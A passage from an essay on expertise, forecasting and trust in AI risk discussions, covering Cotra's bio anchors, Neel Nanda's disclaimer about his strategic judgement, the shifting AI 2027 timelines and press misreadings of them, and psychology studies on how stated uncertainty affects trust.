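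It is harder to say whether a wish to sound moderate caused Cotra's error. One of Alexander's readers suggested that if she had got algorithmic progress right, she might have adjusted some other number to keep a reasonable-sounding date. Her downward adjustment is consistent with this, but also with an honest judgement that general AI would improve more slowly than image recognition. She gave that reason at the time and invited readers to disagree.

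### Evidence at the right level

In another forum discussion, a commenter argued that technical precision is often the wrong thing to ask for. When someone warns of a flood, the commenter said, it is more useful to know which direction the water is coming from and where the high ground is than how well the person knows hydrodynamics. The commenter thought that studying the details of today's AI systems to predict whether a vastly more intelligent system would care about people is about as useful as studying beetle neurons to predict whether a government will. No technical fact had moved them as much as the simple thought that building minds far smarter than our own seems dangerous.

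Their opponent accepted that thought, but said it supports only the claim that advanced AI *might* be dangerous. The claim that disaster is *likely* needs much stronger evidence, and people who make it often do appeal to technical arguments. If those arguments aren't their real reasons, debating the arguments is a waste of time.

The flood comparison works well for someone deciding whether to leave the valley, but an engineer choosing the height of a flood wall needs the hydrodynamics. People also know from long experience what floods do, so they can understand a warning with few details. Nobody has that kind of experience with superintelligent AI. The simple argument is probably enough to justify studying the danger and paying for some precautions, but it isn't enough to decide whether a government should accept the losses from a ten-year pause.

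### Asking whether the decision would change

A specialist and an analyst who disagree about a detail can ask whether correcting it would change the decision. A foundation deciding in 2020 whether to fund any AI safety work would probably say yes whether it expected AGI in 2032 or 2050, so it doesn't need to correct Cotra's figure for algorithmic progress. If the foundation is choosing between training students who will be useful in 15 years and hiring people who are useful now, the same figure may determine its choice. Raising Carlsmith's 80% to 100% would change neither decision.

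Before anyone knows how a technical detail will turn out, it is best to ask whether it could change the proposal. The analyst could say that she would drop her proposal if algorithms were improving by less than 50% a year, and the specialist could then say whether the evidence rules that out. Otherwise she can dismiss every inconvenient detail as irrelevant after the fact. They should also vary several numbers at once, because small errors in the same direction add up. Cotra gave readers a tool for trying out other assumptions, but her forecast still gave less than a 10% chance of dates as early as those many forecasters now think most likely. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, thought she should have given ranges for numbers she had treated as fixed, such as algorithmic progress.

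People can't always tell in advance which details to test. *Reality has a surprising amount of detail* warns that "some of them will end up being key" to people's plans, even if they hope otherwise. An analyst who doesn't know that a detail exists can't ask what would happen if it were wrong, so she still needs a specialist to go through the argument and point out what she has missed.

A detail can also matter because of what it reveals about its author. *Contra Alexander's half-defence of bio anchors* compares the nematodes to an economic forecast that allows for both the return of Christ and the arrival of helpful aliens. The two assumptions might cancel out and leave a sensible average, but a prime minister would still question the economist's judgment. Such a detail is a fair reason to check the rest of a report more closely. The same applies to Yudkowsky, who, as one commenter told him,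 got a date and a probability wrong while accusing other people of careless thinking.

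## What it costs to admit the limits of one's expertise

People who work on AI risk often have to speak about subjects they only partly know, and they may fear losing influence if they say where their knowledge ends. Neel Nanda took this risk in 2025, when he told readers to trust him less on strategy. The AI Futures Project took a different risk when it published *AI 2027* and then changed its forecast dates several times, first to later and then to earlier years.

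Nanda admitted ignorance without withdrawing any particular opinion, much as a family doctor does when she says she isn't a heart specialist. AI Futures still claimed to know something about forecasting AI, but changed its answer as new evidence came in. This is more like a heart specialist changing his diagnosis after a scan. He may be as competent as ever, though a patient who hears three diagnoses in a year might start to doubt that.

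### How readers took Nanda's disclaimer

One commenter praised Nanda for doing "the quite difficult thing" of asking people to see him as less expert, and hoped others would do the same. The forum's moderators featured the post. He doesn't seem to have lost any standing, and 80,000 Hours interviewed him at length a few months later, partly about strategy.

But Nanda was in an unusually safe position, because his job is interpretability research and he was disclaiming skill at something else. Someone applying for her first strategy job who writes that her strategic judgement is unproven is disclaiming the skill the employer is hiring for. Another commenter wanted more people to state their incompetence in some areas, except perhaps when it would be bad PR.

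The disclaimer may also have failed to do what Nanda wanted. One reader compared him to the hero of Monty Python's *Life of Brian*, who tells a crowd that he isn't the Messiah and convinces them that he is. The reader thought that some junior researchers would still defer to Nanda even if he read the whole post aloud after every talk, because they would see his modesty as another reason to trust him. Nanda agreed and found this annoying, though he admitted that people's respect for his opinions was useful to him.

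### AI 2027 moves later

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes a future in which AI takes over AI research in 2027 and soon becomes far more capable than people. In one of its two endings, AI kills everyone. Kokotajlo and colleagues chose 2027 because they thought it was the most likely single year, but their median dates were later.

The most likely year for AGI and the median year can easily differ. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 14% chance of arriving before 2027, 18% in 2027, 14% in 2028 and 10% in 2029, and spreads the rest thinly over later years. The most likely year is 2027, but the chance of AGI by the end of that year is only 32%, and the median falls in 2029.

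The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* lists the median dates forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the group, and his co-author Eli Lifland. The last row applies the change of about a year and a half that the group announced in April 2026.

| When they gave the forecast | Kokotajlo's median for AGI | Lifland's median for AGI |
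|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| Summer 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

In November 2025 Kokotajlo wrote that his team's dates had been later than 2027 when they published AI 2027, and were now a bit later still. Transformer's *The worst (and funniest) AI takes of 2025* (2025) listed this remark with an OpenAI employee's response, "bro what." Marcus, in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*, claimed that American policy had been built around a fantasy, and reported that the White House adviser Sriram Krishnan was angry at having been misled. Marcus also wrote that AGI was not coming in President Trump's second term. Kokotajlo had not conceded this, since a median of 2030 can leave a large chance of AGI before January 2029.

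In January the Guardian ran a story on the change, which the Irish Examiner carried as *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*. It said the authors had moved their forecast for fully autonomous coding from 2027 to the early 2030s and now expected superintelligence in 2034. The story mentioned that 2027 had been a "most likely" guess. But as AI Futures Project complained, several newspapers had compared the old most likely year with a new figure of a different kind, and had treated a forecast based on Lifland's estimates as Kokotajlo's. Kokotajlo's own median for AGI had moved by two or three years.

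The misreading persisted into October, when *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034* (Voss, 2026) reported that Kokotajlo had moved his median from 2027 to 2034. Both dates were wrong, and he had since moved his forecast earlier.

The authors deserve some of the blame. Eight days after publication, Randaly's *Comments on "AI 2027"* (2025) called the title "very odd" because the authors' median dates for a superhuman coder were 2028, 2030 and 2033. The authors didn't add a note about this to the front page until November, and they have admitted that they didn't report the old medians very prominently. So people were mocking them partly for changing their minds and partly for a title that gave their most likely year but not their later medians.

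### AI 2027 moves earlier

In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the AI Futures Project reminded readers that it had promised to update its forecasts in both directions. Kokotajlo moved his median for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. An automated coder is an AI so useful that an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using it for software engineering.

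Some of the reasons were measurements, such as METR's faster trend for new models, and another was a judgement. Kokotajlo had thought an automated coder would need a time horizon of three working years at an 80% success rate, but he cut this to one year because Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him. Going from one year to three takes about 1.6 doublings, so at his new estimate of four months per doubling, this change alone would bring the date forward by about six months.

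The move attracted much less attention than the one in January. *AI Timeline Forecasters Just Moved Their Predictions 1.5 Years Closer* (AI Productivity, 2026) reported it accurately, but large news outlets seem to have mostly ignored it. Colleagues responded by comparing dates. One forecaster commenting on the forum copy of *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) first placed his own views between Kokotajlo's and Lifland's, then rechecked his numbers and wrote that this hadn't been very accurate and that his views weren't very stable.

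In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) moved the dates slightly earlier again in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* and said they felt "somewhat more confident" because their model and evidence had improved. Three months later, METR's report on Anthropic seemed to show that AI was already speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7. Even the most aggressive version of the August model had given this less than a 4% chance.

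In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast that AI would probably surpass the best human AI researchers in 2027 and gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to do all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. They said plainly that their model had been wrong and discussed possible reasons.

This time critics called them both too slow and too fast. Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, thought the new dates were a move in the right direction but that the reaction should have come months earlier, since AI companies had already described how quickly their work was speeding up. He also worried that some people were now overreacting. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, argued that METR's study of the automation of AI research doesn't show that AI would soon surpass experts in every other field. He had largely endorsed METR's findings in an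 earlier post, so he was changing his mind too. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) pointed out that outsiders could not check the most important evidence because Anthropic had redacted it.

Frequent changes are not a sign of bad forecasting in themselves. Suppose a forecaster gives an event a 40% chance, and knows that next month's data will either raise this to 60% or lower it to 30%. For the 40% to be right today, the chance of the rise must be one in three:

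(1/3 × 60%) + (2/3 × 30%) = 40%

A good forecaster can't predict which way her estimate will move on average, because if she expected it to rise, she should already have given a higher figure. A long run of changes in one direction suggests that she reacts too slowly. Lifland's median for AGI moved from 2060 in 2021 to 2050, 2038, 2035, 2032 and then 2031 by April 2025, so he was probably too cautious about updating in those years. The later moves in both directions seem closer to what a good forecaster would produce, though the November surprise shows that the model was still wrong about something important.

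### Experiments on confidence and trust

Admitting the limits of one's expertise probably puts a speaker at some disadvantage. Listeners who can't judge an argument may rely on how sure the speaker sounds. A journalist needs a headline, and a funder choosing between two similar applicants may prefer the one who promises a clear answer. *AI 2027* drew almost a million visitors within weeks, and Vice-President Vance appeared to refer to it in an interview. A title with a range of years would probably have been less memorable.

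Experiments suggest that how people express uncertainty affects whether others think less of them. Gaertig and Simmons (2018), in *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?*, ran 11 studies in which 4,806 people received advice before forecasting an uncertain event. Participants thought less of advisers who said they were "not sure", but not of advisers who gave a range or a probability, or who said one outcome was more likely than another. When they had to choose between an adviser who gave certain advice and one who gave uncertain advice, they more often chose the uncertain one.

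Van der Bles and colleagues (2020) got a similar result in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*. They ran five experiments with 5,780 people, including one on the BBC News website. Participants read figures on subjects such as immigration and global warming, sometimes with a numerical range or a verbal statement that the figure was uncertain. Participants noticed the uncertainty, but it reduced their trust in the number and its source only slightly, and mostly when the text expressed it in words. AI Futures should therefore lose little trust by publishing ranges, as long as readers see them, but many readers saw only "2027".

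Modesty may even increase trust. *The effect of seeing scientists as intellectually humble on trust in scientists and their research* (Koetke and colleagues, 2024) reports five studies with 2,034 participants. In three of them, participants read about a scientist who was either high or low in intellectual humility, the willingness to accept that one might be wrong. Those who read about the humble scientist trusted the scientist more and were readier to believe the research. Because this compares high humility with low, the difference could come from humility raising trust or arrogance lowering it. The comparison also doesn't show that scientists would gain trust by listing what they don't know.

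Most speakers would welcome this effect, but Nanda wanted people to trust him less on one subject. If the effect applies to him, his disclaimer could make people defer more to all his views, as the reader who mentioned *Life of Brian* feared.

Confident speakers lose their advantage when others discover their mistakes. In *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility* (2007), Tenney and colleagues asked people to judge the testimony of witnesses. A mistake hurt a witness's credibility more if the witness had been confident about it, and unsure witnesses could end up seeming more credible than confident ones. This gives specialists a reason to say which of their claims are guesses, because a wrong guess is then less likely to damage trust in their other claims.

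Tenney and colleagues found an exception in *Is overconfidence a social liability?* (2019). Participants assessing potential collaborators or advisers at first preferred the overconfident ones. After learning how these people had actually performed, participants thought worse of those who had stated their confidence in words than of cautious people. But they still preferred those who had shown confidence only through their manner to the cautious ones, partly because that confidence wasn't tied to a claim anyone could check. A strategist who sounds authoritative but never gives a date may keep this advantage for years, whereas anyone could see AI Futures change the dates it gave.

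Reversals can do harm even when the evidence justifies them. *Model uncertainty, political contestation, and public trust in science* (Kreps and Kriner, 2020) reports five survey experiments with more than 6,000 Americans on covid-19 projections. Playing down uncertainty could raise support in the short term, but a later reversal could weaken this gain or even reduce trust in science. Something similar happened to *AI 2027*, which stated its uncertainty in the text but not in the title.

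Other specialists may be more forgiving. *The Reputational Consequences of Failed Replications and Wrongness Admission among Scientists* (Fetterman and Sassenberg, 2015) surveyed 281 published scientists about a case in which other researchers had failed to reproduce a finding. The scientists thought that admitting the error would harm the original scientist's reputation less than refusing to admit it. They also tended to overestimate how much a failed replication would hurt their own reputations.

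Even so, few scientists publicly admit doubts about their own work. The Loss-of-Confidence Project invited psychologists to explain why they no longer trusted one of their published findings. Rohrer and colleagues (2021) published 13 of these statements in *Putting the Self in Self-Correction*. They also surveyed just over 300 researchers from various fields and found that 44% had lost confidence in at least one of their findings, but that these doubts rarely reached the public record. Researchers with doubts may have been more likely to answer the survey, so the true share could be lower. Still, researchers probably do keep many of their doubts private, and AI strategists may do the same.

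These results apply only partly to AI risk. Most participants were judging strangers, and their ratings had no effect on anyone's job or funding. The experiments on exposed overconfidence also told participants who had been right, whereas it may never be clear whether a forecast about losing control of AI was right. A bold strategist is therefore less likely to be penalized for being wrong than a bold witness in an experiment. The results probably apply best to claims that people can check soon, and to audiences such as AI company staff, who notice bluffing. None of the studies measured whether a modest analyst loses her place to a bolder one over several years, which may be what analysts fear most.

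### Labels, reasoning transparency and their failures

One custom for admitting uncertainty among people who write about AI risk on forums is the "epistemic status", a short note at the top of a post on how sure the author is. In the note on his 2017 post about hiring strategists, Flynn wrote that the post was his current best guess, that he might be wrong, and that he wouldn't be surprised if his views changed.

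This is honest, but the same note would fit almost any essay. If careful and careless authors both use it routinely, it doesn't help readers tell them apart. Flynn's account of his recruiting experience and his endnotes on readers' objections are more useful. Readers can see from his later label, "No longer endorsed", that he changed his mind about something important, but not whether he still believes, for example, that disentanglement is a rare talent.

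Luke Muehlhauser's guide *Reasoning Transparency* (2017), written at Open Philanthropy, advises writers to begin with a summary of their main conclusions, show which considerations matter most to them, and say how confident they are in each major claim and what kind of support they have for it. An analyst recommending a watermarking rule might write: "I am about 70% sure this would help. I read three papers and spoke to one engineer, and I would drop the idea if users could easily remove the mark." A reader can then see how thin the evidence is and whom to ask next, though the 70% may still be little more than a feeling.

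Some people say they don't work on strategy. Buck Shlegeris suggested asking researchers whether they try hard to have good strategic views, because many will readily admit that they don't. Admitting this is easy and keeps people from treating a casual remark as considered advice. It would be even more useful if the researcher then named someone who has studied the question. But asking won't identify someone who tries hard and still has bad strategic views.

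A disclaimer can also protect a claim from criticism. Lifland and colleagues wrote in November that their modelling might contain errors, but that these were very unlikely to undermine the main conclusions. Someone who then finds an error has already been told that it probably doesn't matter. They also published their methods in detail and asked for corrections, and they had earlier promised $500 to a critic who found mistakes in the original model, though they still rejected his main objections. It would have been better to say which error would change the conclusion, for instance by giving the date they would forecast if METR's estimate of the speed-up were wrong.

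Audiences can ignore even a clear disclaimer if it is separate from the claim. METR said its figures for GPT-5.6 Sol were not robust, but people can quote one of them without that warning. *AI 2027* stated its uncertainty several times, but people could repeat the title without reading the text. One reader suggested renaming it something like "If AI was 2027".
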